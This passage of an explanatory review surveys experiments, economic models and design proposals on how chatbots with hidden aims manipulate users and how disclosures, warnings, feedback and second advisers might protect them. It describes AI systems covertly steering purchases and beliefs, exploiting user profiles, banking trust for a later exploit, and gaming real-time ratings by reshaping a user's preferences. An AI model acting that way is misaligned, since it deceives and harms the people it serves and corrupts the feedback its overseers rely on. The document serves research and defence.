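# Protecting users from manipulation by AI: explanations, adaptive interaction, feedback and shared decisions

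## What manipulation by AI is and how protection from it is measured

Manipulation by AI is influence that an AI system exerts by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it, often while its aim stays hidden. People now ask chatbots what to buy, where to put their savings and how to resolve a quarrel with a friend, and these systems can also steer their decisions. A system may do this because an operator instructed it to or because training unintentionally produced the habit. Researchers have proposed defences such as explanations, warnings, feedback and second opinions, and have begun to test how much of this influence they remove.

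*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot steered people towards sponsored books. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a title from a catalogue of real Kindle books. They had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored, without telling participants. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, and 22.4% of them chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. Others talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose sponsored titles, and 61.2% of them did. Because the sponsorship was random, differences between the books cannot explain the gap. Their position on the screen cannot explain it either, because only 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored title when a chatbot showed those titles first but described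 them neutrally. Fewer than one in four of the participants the chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any push. The shop existed only for the experiment, but the choice was real because participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead.

### Persuasion, deception and honest error

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, and much of it is harmless. A chatbot persuades when it truthfully tells a reader that a novel has the slow plot they asked for, and the reader can check that reason and reject it. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a post for Google DeepMind, contrasts a model that supplies facts for a well-informed decision about health with one that uses fear to press a person into a bad decision. Both models are persuading, but the one that uses fear is also manipulating.

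Deception means deliberately planting a false belief. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) both treat it as a special case of manipulation. A manipulator doesn't have to lie. The bookshop chatbot could have praised real virtues of a sponsored thriller without mentioning the unsponsored one that suited the reader better.

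An AI can also give bad advice without steering anyone, for example by misremembering a plot or misjudging what the reader meant by "light". Such a system is an erring AI, whereas a steering AI pursues an aim the user has not been told about. An erring AI's mistakes may cluster, but not around a goal, and nothing in the system works to hide them from the user. A steering AI's bad advice tends to favour its aim, and the system can adapt its next argument to whatever doubt the user has just voiced. Evidence about one kind therefore does not carry over to the other without further work. If an explanation helps people catch an erring AI's mistakes, it still needs to be tested against a steering AI that chooses its explanations to avoid being caught.

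*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable answers, which then reinforce what the user already thought. *AI Watchdog* (2026) lists this sort of flattery among the "dark patterns" of chatbots (habits that push users towards choices against their interest), along with favouring certain brands, implying human feelings and quietly making changes the user did not ask for. These behaviours can arise without any operator planning them, and whether they count as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined.

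### Hidden influence or corrupted reasoning

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how they decide. "Covertly" means that the targets are unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. Their argument is based on self-government. Everyone is under many influences all the time, but people can weigh the ones they know about and still decide for themselves, which they cannot do with a hidden influence. People who find out afterwards that they were manipulated feel "played", which they do not feel after open persuasion or even a threat.

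The bookshop experiment gives this some support. After the shopping task, Salvi and colleagues told participants which titles were sponsored and let them reconsider whether to keep the book or take the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points among those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1.2 points among users of the search page, a drop that was not statistically significant. Most people who had chosen the book still kept it, however, so if they felt manipulated, the feeling was not strong enough to make them give it up.

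The obvious problem for the hidden-influence account is manipulation that the target recognizes. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a user each evening how lonely it will be if he logs off. He knows what it is doing and stays anyway. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually a covert attempt that the target noticed, and that strictly speaking the manipulator succeeds only when the target is unaware. That seems wrong in the companion case, since the tactic kept the user online.

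The rival account holds that influence is manipulative because of what it does to reasoning, whether or not it is hidden. The philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation as inducing a "faulty mental state", such as fear out of proportion to the danger. In a 2022 article on online manipulation, subtitled "sometimes hidden, always careless", the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that a manipulator cares whether the influence works but not whether it gives the target good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues draw on both and define manipulation by its process, as influence that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. On this view, the guilt-tripping companion manipulates even a user who recognizes the tactic.

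The choice between these accounts affects how defences are judged. If manipulation is wrong because it is hidden, a notice that reveals the chatbot's aim ends the manipulation almost by definition. If it is wrong because it damages reasoning, the notice is only one possible defence, and it takes an experiment to show whether it works. The second, wider account is safer to test against. It also better covers steering that results from training, because influence can be careless without being planned. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, go further and drop intention altogether. Their review of 27 articles counts an interface design as harmful if it has harmful effects, partly because outsiders can rarely establish what a designer meant.

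European law sets a higher threshold. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only where these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm", as Akbulut and colleagues stress. (Article 50 separately covers telling people that they are talking to an AI.) The bookshop chatbot would probably be allowed, because ending up with a different thriller is not significant harm. Nearly everything researchers can ethically do to volunteers also falls below this threshold. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measure smaller effects, and argue that a slight harm to each person can add up to a large one across a society.

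### Four families of defence and what they look like

Explanations, disclosures and warnings give users information alongside the advice. An explanation gives the reasons for a particular output. Bhatt and Mayer (2026), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction*, imagine a designer who points at a button and says "resize". The screen shows a proposal to enlarge the button to 150% and lists the signals behind it: the spoken word, a gesture with an 85% match, and the direction of the designer's gaze. A disclosure tells users about the adviser, for example that it is an AI, that a title is sponsored, or that the chatbot has instructions to sell. In the interface that Smith and colleagues built, the warning is a small tag under a chatbot's reply that shows the kind of pressure in it (emotional, cognitive or social), and a click highlights the phrase and explains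 how it may be influencing the reader.

In adaptive interaction, the interface changes what it shows based on an estimate of the user's knowledge, trust or state. If someone has accepted ten suggestions in a row, each within two seconds, an adaptive assistant might hold back the eleventh until they have typed their own answer. Making people think before they see the advice is called cognitive forcing, and a system can also apply it to every user without adapting.

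Feedback to the user reports how accurate the person or the AI has been, for instance that the assistant was right in six of the last nine cases. Feedback from the user consists of ratings, corrections and reports. The controls in Bhatt and Mayer's scenarios let users accept, reject or modify each suggestion. In one scenario, a warehouse worker overrides a robot's stopping distance with "1m instead", and the system applies the correction and logs it as a preference for next time.

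Shared decisions bring in another judge, which may be a second AI commenting in a side panel or a colleague who has to approve. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, writes one version as a rule. Let u(x) be the system's uncertainty about a case x, and τ a threshold:

- if u(x) ≤ τ, show the model's output;
- if u(x) > τ, send the case to human review or a safe fallback.

The user would see either an answer or a notice that a person is reviewing the case. Referring uncertain cases to a person suits an AI that makes mistakes, but an AI that manipulates users may not be uncertain, and its advice would then reach them without review.

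Much of this work is still at the design stage. Bhatt and Mayer say that they have built no working system and run no user studies. *Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026), a self-described position paper, proposes explanations that improve through a loop of dialogue, user feedback and institutional oversight. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration through Adaptive Interaction and Explainability* (Li, 2025) outlines in two pages a research plan for adaptive systems that users can understand and attackers cannot easily subvert. Basir argues for his architecture with worked cases. These proposals show what a defence might look like, but they are not evidence that one protects users.

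### How experiments create steering and measure it

To test a defence against manipulation, researchers first need an AI that steers people's choices and a way to measure its influence. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants either purchasing decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchasing scenarios, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product that probably did not exist, a product well over budget, and one with a low initial price followed by a subscription. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10 before and after talking with an AI agent for at least ten turns.

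All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The neutral agent had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative agent had one of the harmful options as a hidden target. Its scoring scheme gave 100 points if the user came to prefer the target, 50 for another harmful option, and none for the good one. The strategy-enhanced agent had the same target and scoring, plus a catalogue of psychological tactics, including charm, guilt trips and false urgency. The table shows the share of decisions that switched.

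| Scenarios | Agent | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Purchases | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Purchases | Strategy-enhanced | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Strategy-enhanced | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the results section. In their abstract, Sabour and colleagues report harmful switches for purchases at 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the manipulative one, a gap of about 27 points instead of 33, which is still large.

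The catalogue of tactics did not raise the rate of harmful switches, because the model found its own tactics when given only a hidden goal. With purchases, the catalogue shifted ratings somewhat further, but it also made the hidden motive easier to notice. Without any prompting, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of such a motive, against 13.2% with the plain manipulative agent. Even so, most people in every group found their agent helpful.

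In the neutral rows, more than a quarter of purchase decisions went wrong after a talk with an agent that had no hidden goal. Without this comparison group, manipulation would have appeared to cause all the wrong decisions. The decisions were also hypothetical. Participants made them on behalf of an imaginary customer with a scripted question, and nobody lost any money.

Google DeepMind's studies are much larger and add behaviour with something at stake. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine of them with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with written arguments, then gave their view again. Afterwards they had chances to act on it. They could sign a petition, for example,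 or give up part of their bonus to support a cause, stake it on an investment or spend it on a trial of a food supplement. (The causes, funds and supplements were inventions, as the researchers explained at the end.)

The model received one of two sets of instructions. Under explicit steering, it had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises or invented urgency. Under non-explicit steering, it had the covert goal but was told not to deceive or make up facts. An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight such cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so the model sometimes used manipulative cues without being told to.

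The explicit version of the chatbot gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the non-explicit version, but the two did not differ significantly in their success on policy questions, where both influenced people more than the cards did on most measures. In finance, the explicit version did better at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing them or getting people to invest. In health, it reversed more views than the cards, while the non-explicit version strengthened fewer. Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned some group. These are correlations, and a model may well appeal to fear when a user is already resisting. Still, removing only the frightening phrases from a chatbot's replies might not reduce its influence.

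The success figures show only how a slanted chatbot compares with slanted reading material, because the cards were one-sided too. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that unusually convincing cards partly explain the weak result in health. The figures may also include people who changed their minds because they heard a good argument, so the researchers speak of "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy.

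### What a defence can change, and by how much

A defence can act on recognition, trust, belief or behaviour. Recognition is whether people notice that the AI is steering them. Salvi and colleagues measured it by asking shoppers whether they had sensed any bias and which titles the system had favoured. Trust is how people rate the adviser, for instance on a seven-point scale of sincerity or reliability. Belief is usually measured as belief shift, the rating of a statement after the conversation minus the rating before. A common measure of behaviour is the compliance rate, the share of decision points at which a person picks the option the AI was steering towards. A defence can change one of these without changing the others. *AI Watchdog* treats detecting manipulation and resisting it as possibly distinct challenges, so evidence that a defence improves recognition is not enough to show that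 it protects people's decisions.

Researchers often sum up protection as a relative reduction:

relative reduction = 1 − (shift with the defence ÷ shift without it)

In an invented example, a steering chatbot moves the average rating of "I should put my savings into a single share" from 40 to 60, a shift of 20 points. With a warning on the screen, the rating moves from 40 to 45, a shift of 5. The relative reduction is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. Cutting a shift of 2 points to half a point would also give 75%, but that change is too small to matter, so studies should report the shifts alongside the percentage.

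The formula understates protection when applied to compliance rates, because some people would have picked the target anyway. In the bookshop, a perfect defence against the persuasive chatbot would have cut compliance from 61.2% to the 20% expected by chance, but the formula would score it at only 67%. Subtracting the 20% from both rates first gives the correct score of 100%.

A high score has another weakness, which shows only when the chatbot is sometimes honest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers test two warnings, each on a steering chatbot and on an honest one that gives sound advice. Without a warning, each chatbot moves users by 20 points.

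| | Shift towards the steering chatbot's aim | Shift towards the honest chatbot's sound advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 20 | 20 |
| Warning A | 5 | 18 |
| Warning B | 5 | 5 |

In an experiment with the steering chatbot alone, both warnings would score 75%. But warning A helps people tell good advice from bad, while warning B makes them stop listening, so they lose three quarters of the benefit of sound advice. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Warning B replaces overreliance (accepting advice when it is wrong) with the opposite mistake of rejecting advice when it is right. Smith and colleagues name indiscriminate distrust as a danger of badly calibrated warnings, but their experiment could not have detected such distrust because all participants, with and without the warnings, talked to a manipulative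 agent.

A defence that taught people to ignore every chatbot could prevent helpful influence as well as harm. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, participants switched to the best option in 31.7% of purchase decisions after interacting with the neutral agent.

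## Why each defence might work and how a manipulator could use it

The argument for telling users what an adviser wants comes from research on shoppers. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposes that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. For example, a shopper who has heard "this offer ends tonight" a dozen times treats it as information about the seller rather than the product. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of online notes on this research, divides this knowledge into beliefs about what sways buyers, which tactics marketers use, whether those tactics work and are fair, and what each side is trying to achieve.

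A disclosure supplies one of these beliefs directly. If a bookshop chatbot says that it earns a commission on certain titles, the reader doesn't have to work out the motive behind its praise. The same notes cite a 2000 study by Campbell and Kirmani, which found that whether people infer such a motive depends on how easily the idea comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A disclosure helps bring the motive to mind but doesn't free up mental capacity, and a chatbot can use up much of that capacity with questions and comparisons before recommending a book.

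People also need to know the tactic. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics, and most people may not yet know what a chatbot does in a long private conversation. Inoculation is meant to fill this gap by teaching people a tactic before they meet it. A manipulator could also use a disclosure to gain trust. In Friestad and Wright's model, people use a sales attempt to revise their opinion of the seller as well as of the product. An adviser that volunteers that it earns a commission may therefore seem unusually honest, and people may give its next recommendation more weight.

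Explanations have a simpler justification: users can check a reason and reject it. But Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi argue in *Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation* that an explanation can itself be a tool of manipulation. They distinguish three cases: the explanation is wrong or biased but the goal is the one the user agreed to, the explanation is correct but the goal has changed, or both have gone wrong. The second case is the hardest to catch. Suppose someone asks a health app for help with sleep, and the app recommends a costly programme because it will help them lose weight. That may be true, so a tool that checked explanations for errors would not flag it. Carli and colleagues add that an explanation that takes too much effort to follow can lead people to pay less attention and decide more hastily, so a manipulator could also gain by explaining too much.

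Openness is certain to prevent manipulation only if manipulation has to be hidden, but a tactic can impair people's reasoning even when they know about it. A countdown timer can panic a buyer who knows why the shop put it there. Carli and colleagues say that manipulation is just as likely when somebody has declared it. They offer no measurements to support this, and the claim seems too strong, since some buyers will surely calm down once they know what the timer is for.

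### What a fully informed user still buys

Economic theory offers a stricter test of openness, because it can describe a user who knows everything about the adviser and reasons without error. Economists here use "persuasion" narrowly, to mean influencing behaviour by providing information (Kamenica, 2019). This definition excludes threats, bribes and appeals to panic.

Suppose that a product suits the user with probability 0.3. A suitable product benefits the user as much as an unsuitable one costs them, so they buy if they think it at least 50% likely to be suitable. Without advice they never buy. An adviser who earns a commission on every sale recommends all suitable products and a share q of the unsuitable ones. By Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the user who sees a recommendation believes that

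P(suitable | recommended) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

This equals 0.5 when 0.7q = 0.3, so q = 3/7. Out of 100 products, the adviser then recommends the 30 suitable ones and 30 of the 70 unsuitable ones. The user buys all 60, knowing that half are unsuitable.

The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), where the adviser is a prosecutor and the user is a judge. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions, but still convicts 60%. Bayes's rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the starting 30%, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. In the shop, the adviser divides the products into 40 that the user is certain to reject and 60 that are just good enough to buy. If q were larger, the user's belief would fall below 0.5 and the user would buy nothing.

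The table compares this outcome with others. The last column counts one point for each suitable purchase and subtracts one for each unsuitable purchase.

| Per 100 products | Suitable ones bought | Unsuitable ones bought | Net benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adviser | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commission-earning adviser, user believes every recommendation | 30 | 70 | −40 |
| Commission-earning adviser, user knows the policy | 30 | 30 | 0 |
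| Honest adviser | 30 | 0 | +30 |

A trusting user does worst because the adviser can recommend everything. Telling that user what the adviser's policy is prevents 40 of the 70 bad purchases (57%), but the user still ends up no better off than with no adviser. Neither definition of manipulation covers the remaining bad purchases, since the adviser hides nothing and the user reasons perfectly.

The adviser doesn't have to lie, either. It could pick a test that all suitable products and three in seven unsuitable ones pass, then truthfully report whether each product passes. An explanation such as "it has the long battery life you asked for" might report the result of such a test. Admitting which products fail helps to sell the rest. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells some customers that a model is not for them, which makes him credible enough to persuade the rest to buy.

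The result assumes that user and adviser start from the same probability of 0.3, that the user has no other source of information and, most importantly, that the adviser sticks to a policy the user knows. If the adviser could secretly switch to recommending everything, a rational user would expect the switch and ignore the advice. A chatbot that follows the same instructions in millions of conversations comes closer to having a fixed policy than a human salesman does, but users normally cannot see those instructions. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that an adviser who can commit to a policy in this way does at least as well as in any other form of communication with a rational user, so 60% is the maximum for such users. Rational users can always ignore advice, so on average it cannot leave them worse off than having no advice. If an adviser does leave people worse off on average, they must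 be misjudging its policy or reasoning badly, and a defence can address either problem.

A user can do better than zero by being harder to convince. Suppose they refuse to buy unless they are 75% sure, and the adviser knows it. The adviser must then cut q to 1/7, which gives 30 suitable purchases and 10 unsuitable ones, a net benefit of 20. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention in a footnote that a receiver who commits to refusing anything short of certainty forces the sender to reveal everything. This is a theoretical argument for stubborn scepticism, but the user must keep refusing even when they are 60% sure and would gain on average by buying. The strategy also works only if the adviser adjusts to it. If the adviser keeps q at 3/7, the user buys nothing and misses out on the 30 suitable products.

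### A second adviser with the opposite interest

The user could also have a savings app whose maker profits when they keep their money. If the app can prove a product unsuitable whenever that is true, for instance by pointing to the line in the specification that rules it out, the shop's adviser still recommends 60 products, but the app proves 30 of them unsuitable. The user buys the other 30, all of which are suitable, so purchases fall from 60% to 30%. The user does as well as they would with an honest adviser, even though both advisers serve companies with a financial interest in the choice.

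Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, reach the same result by adding a defence lawyer to their courtroom. A user who thinks a product is 60% likely to suit them is about to buy it, so the savings app has nothing to lose by revealing more. At 40%, the user is about to walk away, so the shop's adviser has nothing to lose. Either adviser can add information, and neither can take away what the other has provided, so one or the other has a reason to reveal more until the user is certain.

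The economists Milgrom and Roberts studied this idea in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), which examines when competition between parties with verifiable information brings out everything relevant. A sophisticated user who knows what can be proved, and what the adviser wants, may not need competition. If a seller could easily prove that a product is suitable and doesn't, a sceptical buyer assumes the product is unsuitable. Competition is generally not enough for a less sophisticated user, but if the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, this can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication. A second adviser with opposed interests is therefore an attractive defence, because ordinary users would not have to become experts on the first adviser.

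The protection disappears if the advisers want the same thing. Two chatbots that both earn commission on the product have no reason to tell more to a user who is already buying 60% of what they see. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, full disclosure is still a possible outcome, since neither adviser can hide what the other reveals, but both would prefer the outcome with less information. Advisers who share only some interests can also leave users partly uninformed. In another version of the courtroom example, the lawyers disagree about the verdict on a confessed terrorist, but neither wants to help terrorist organizations learn whether the CIA used torture, so some uncertainty can remain after the trial. Similarly, two shopping assistants from rival companies might expose each other's bad products without mentioning that the user could buy nothing.

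Rivals may also be unable to expose each other. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two drug companies that can each reveal only whether their own drug works for a given patient. Each drug has a 20% chance of working. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more than 50% likely to work.

| | Company B stays silent | Company B reveals |
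| --- | --- | --- |
| Company A stays silent | A sells to 25%, B to 25% | A sells to 40%, B to 20% |
| Company A reveals | A sells to 20%, B to 40% | A sells to 34%, B to 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the two companies colluded, both would reveal their evidence, so competition leaves patients less informed. If each company could also publish evidence about its rival's drug, full revelation would again be a possible outcome. The general condition is that each adviser must be able to bring about alone any outcome that is more informative and that all the advisers could bring about together. When this holds, competition cannot leave users with less information than collusion would. A second AI that sees only the first one's reply, and not the products, does not meet this condition.

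Adding more sellers who describe their own offers is a weaker remedy. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), a theoretical paper on sellers in identical positions, shows that disclosure grows with the number of sellers but becomes complete only as that number goes to infinity. A user with two chatbots open therefore can't rely on competition between them to produce full disclosure.

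All of this requires a user who can recognize a proof. If the savings app objects to every product and the user cannot tell sound objections from empty ones, the objections carry no information and the user is back to buying 60%. Gentzkow and Kamenica state that their model rules out drowning, in which one adviser buries another's evidence under useless messages, because it assumes the user processes everything without effort. That assumption fits chatbots poorly. They can produce pages of plausible argument in seconds, so a steering AI that could not refute a rival's proof could still make it hard to find.

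### One model of the user, two objectives

Let m be an adaptive system's estimate of its user. The system picks the message a that maximizes

E[ G(a) | m ]

where G is the goal and E stands for the expected value. For a helpful assistant, G might be 1 if the user ends up with a suitable product and 0 otherwise. For a steering AI, G is 1 if the user buys. The estimate and the calculation can be identical in both systems.

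The shop example shows how the estimate could help a manipulator. Suppose that half the users are easygoing and buy a product if they think the probability that it suits them is at least 0.5. The other half are cautious and need a probability of 0.75, because their loss from an unsuitable purchase is three times their gain from a suitable one. An adviser that cannot tell the two groups apart has to choose one policy for everyone. If it recommends three sevenths of the unsuitable products along with all the suitable ones, it persuades only the easygoing half, who buy 60% of the time, so overall sales are 30%. If it recommends only one seventh of the unsuitable products, it persuades everyone, and sales are 40%. The adviser therefore chooses the stricter policy, and the easygoing users benefit from the others' caution, because they buy 30 suitable and 10 unsuitable products per 100 instead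 of 30 of each.

Once the adviser has a model of each user, it can use a different policy for each group. Cautious users still buy 40%, easygoing users buy 60%, and overall sales rise to 50%. Every additional sale is an unsuitable product sold to an easygoing user, whose net benefit falls from 20 to zero. A helpful assistant with the same estimate would instead reserve its extra checks for the easygoing users. An auditor would have to examine the goal or the results to tell the two systems apart, because their user models are the same.

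Carli and colleagues suggest a compromise they call "adaptivity to the interaction, not to the user". The system would build its explanation from the objections the user raises in the conversation, without a profile of their personality and inclinations. This would prevent a shop from looking up who is easygoing before the conversation starts, but a chatbot could still find out during it. An AI trying to steer the user could also learn from their objections which doubts it needs to overcome.

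Cognitive forcing, which makes people answer before they see the advice, has the same weakness. It gives them a judgement of their own to compare with the advice. But if the adviser has access to that first answer, it can use it to estimate how far the user is from the position it is promoting and adjust its argument to match. This is easy to fix, because the interface can record the answer without passing it to the adviser.

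### Track records

Feedback about an adviser's accuracy gives users some of the knowledge that the fully informed buyer had from the start. A trusting user who keeps track of their purchases will discover that many are unsuitable. In the shop example, learning the policy takes them from −40 points to zero.

However, the way an interface adds up the record matters. The adviser that recommends 30 suitable and 30 unsuitable products, and correctly rejects the other 40, is right in 70 cases out of 100. An interface could truthfully display "70% accurate" even though only half of the adviser's recommendations are suitable. An adviser that rejected every product would also score 70%. Reporting the accuracy of recommendations separately, at 50%, would fix this problem. A steering AI could still build up a good record on cheap products where it has nothing to gain, then use the resulting trust to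 influence one expensive purchase. Weighting each case by its stakes would make this harder, but only after the expensive purchase had entered the record.

### Ratings from users whose preferences can change

Feedback from users should make an AI system serve them better. Users reward good advice and mark down bad advice, and the developer trains the system on these ratings. But advice can change the person who rates it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. In the usual formal model of this training, a system takes an action a in a situation s and receives a reward R(s, a, s′), where s′ is the situation that follows. The paper adds θ, the user's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same action can score differently depending on the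 user's state, and the system's actions can alter that state.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob gives this exposure −100. Once influenced, he gives it +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and that the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings at the time he gives them, over H steps. Exposing him at every step earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

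which is positive whenever H is greater than 2. The best policy is then to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the outset. Nobody has to intend this. The ratings are sincere throughout, and after the first step they are excellent.

Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, so the system should not necessarily follow the natural Bob. For example, a child may hate the first piano lesson and love the later ones, and most people would not call the teacher a manipulator. We therefore cannot determine which influence is legitimate from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose and find a weakness in each.

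| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in preferences the user would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have held without the AI | Gives up on helping the user improve on that path |
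| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, provided preferences develop as they would have without the AI | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, ignoring the future | Still allows quick forms of influence and limits ability |
| Privileged reward | A single one chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the user could come to hold | May permit only inaction |

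Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to real-time reward. The standard method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone has already affected them. Freezing the user's initial preferences can also cause harm. If a therapy chatbot learned those preferences while its user still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it would go on encouraging those patterns. Asking the user again later may not help, because a user whose preferences the system has already shaped may sincerely confirm them.

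Designers can also change how far ahead the system plans. A system that plans only one step ahead cannot carry out a slow campaign to change someone's mind, but it will still serve clickbait, because clickbait brings an immediate reward. A system with a longer horizon can take into account that clickbait drives users away, but it can also benefit from slow campaigns. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for users who have two possible states, uninfluenced and influenced, and cannot return to the first after entering the second. If the influenced user gives higher ratings in the long run than the uninfluenced user ever could, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always influence the user.

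ParetoUD is their own proposed solution. It permits a policy only if every version of the user that the system could produce would judge the policy at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one that no other improves on for every version. A tutor might pass if both the reluctant beginner and the enthusiast they later become would be glad of the lessons. For Bob, whose two versions want opposite things, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

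## Experiments on explanations when the AI makes honest mistakes

Most experiments on explanations use an AI that makes honest mistakes rather than one that tries to steer users. Participants work through tasks with known answers, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. The AI recommends an answer for each task, and some participants, chosen at random, also see an explanation. All participants make their own final decisions. The researchers know which recommendations were wrong, so they can sort the decisions into four kinds.

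| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

If explanations help people tell good advice from bad, people should accept more of the good advice and reject more of the bad. If explanations only make the AI more convincing, people will accept more of both. Overall accuracy alone may not distinguish these two effects.

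Fairly few studies have counted decisions in this way so far. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for studies published since 2018 and found only 22 that met their criteria and measured appropriate reliance by what people did. In 20 of these, the participants were novices, so the findings may not apply to experts.

### Early hopes and a large test

Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to show people why a system gave a particular answer, hoped that people would notice when the reasons made no sense and reject the answer. Early experiments seemed to support this, because people who received explanations from an AI were more accurate than people who worked alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reexamined eight of these experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and concluded that the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people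 it helped. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. Participants could have matched that score by copying every answer, so their improvement may mean only that they copied more.

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran their own experiments, with 1,626 participants and an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for the answer to a logic question. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, so participants could not earn it by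 simply copying the AI's answers.

The AI's advice made people more accurate, but the explanations added no measurable improvement. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that supported the answer. On both beer reviews and logic questions, this kind of explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

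The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that those who saw the AI make obvious mistakes began to rely on it less. In a survey afterwards, 30% of the people judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering logic questions.

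The researchers also coded survey answers from roughly 330 participants who had seen explanations. Only 42% mentioned using them, 9% had used them to skim the text faster, and 5% had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Some people may have used an explanation without mentioning it, but checking seems to have been rare. Even when a researcher improved the explanations by picking the highlighted phrases in the beer reviews by hand, participants were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, though more of them rated its help as useful (70% against 57%).

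### Checking has to be cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice about effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may reasonably accept the answer unchecked. They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, using mazes because the work involved was easy to vary.

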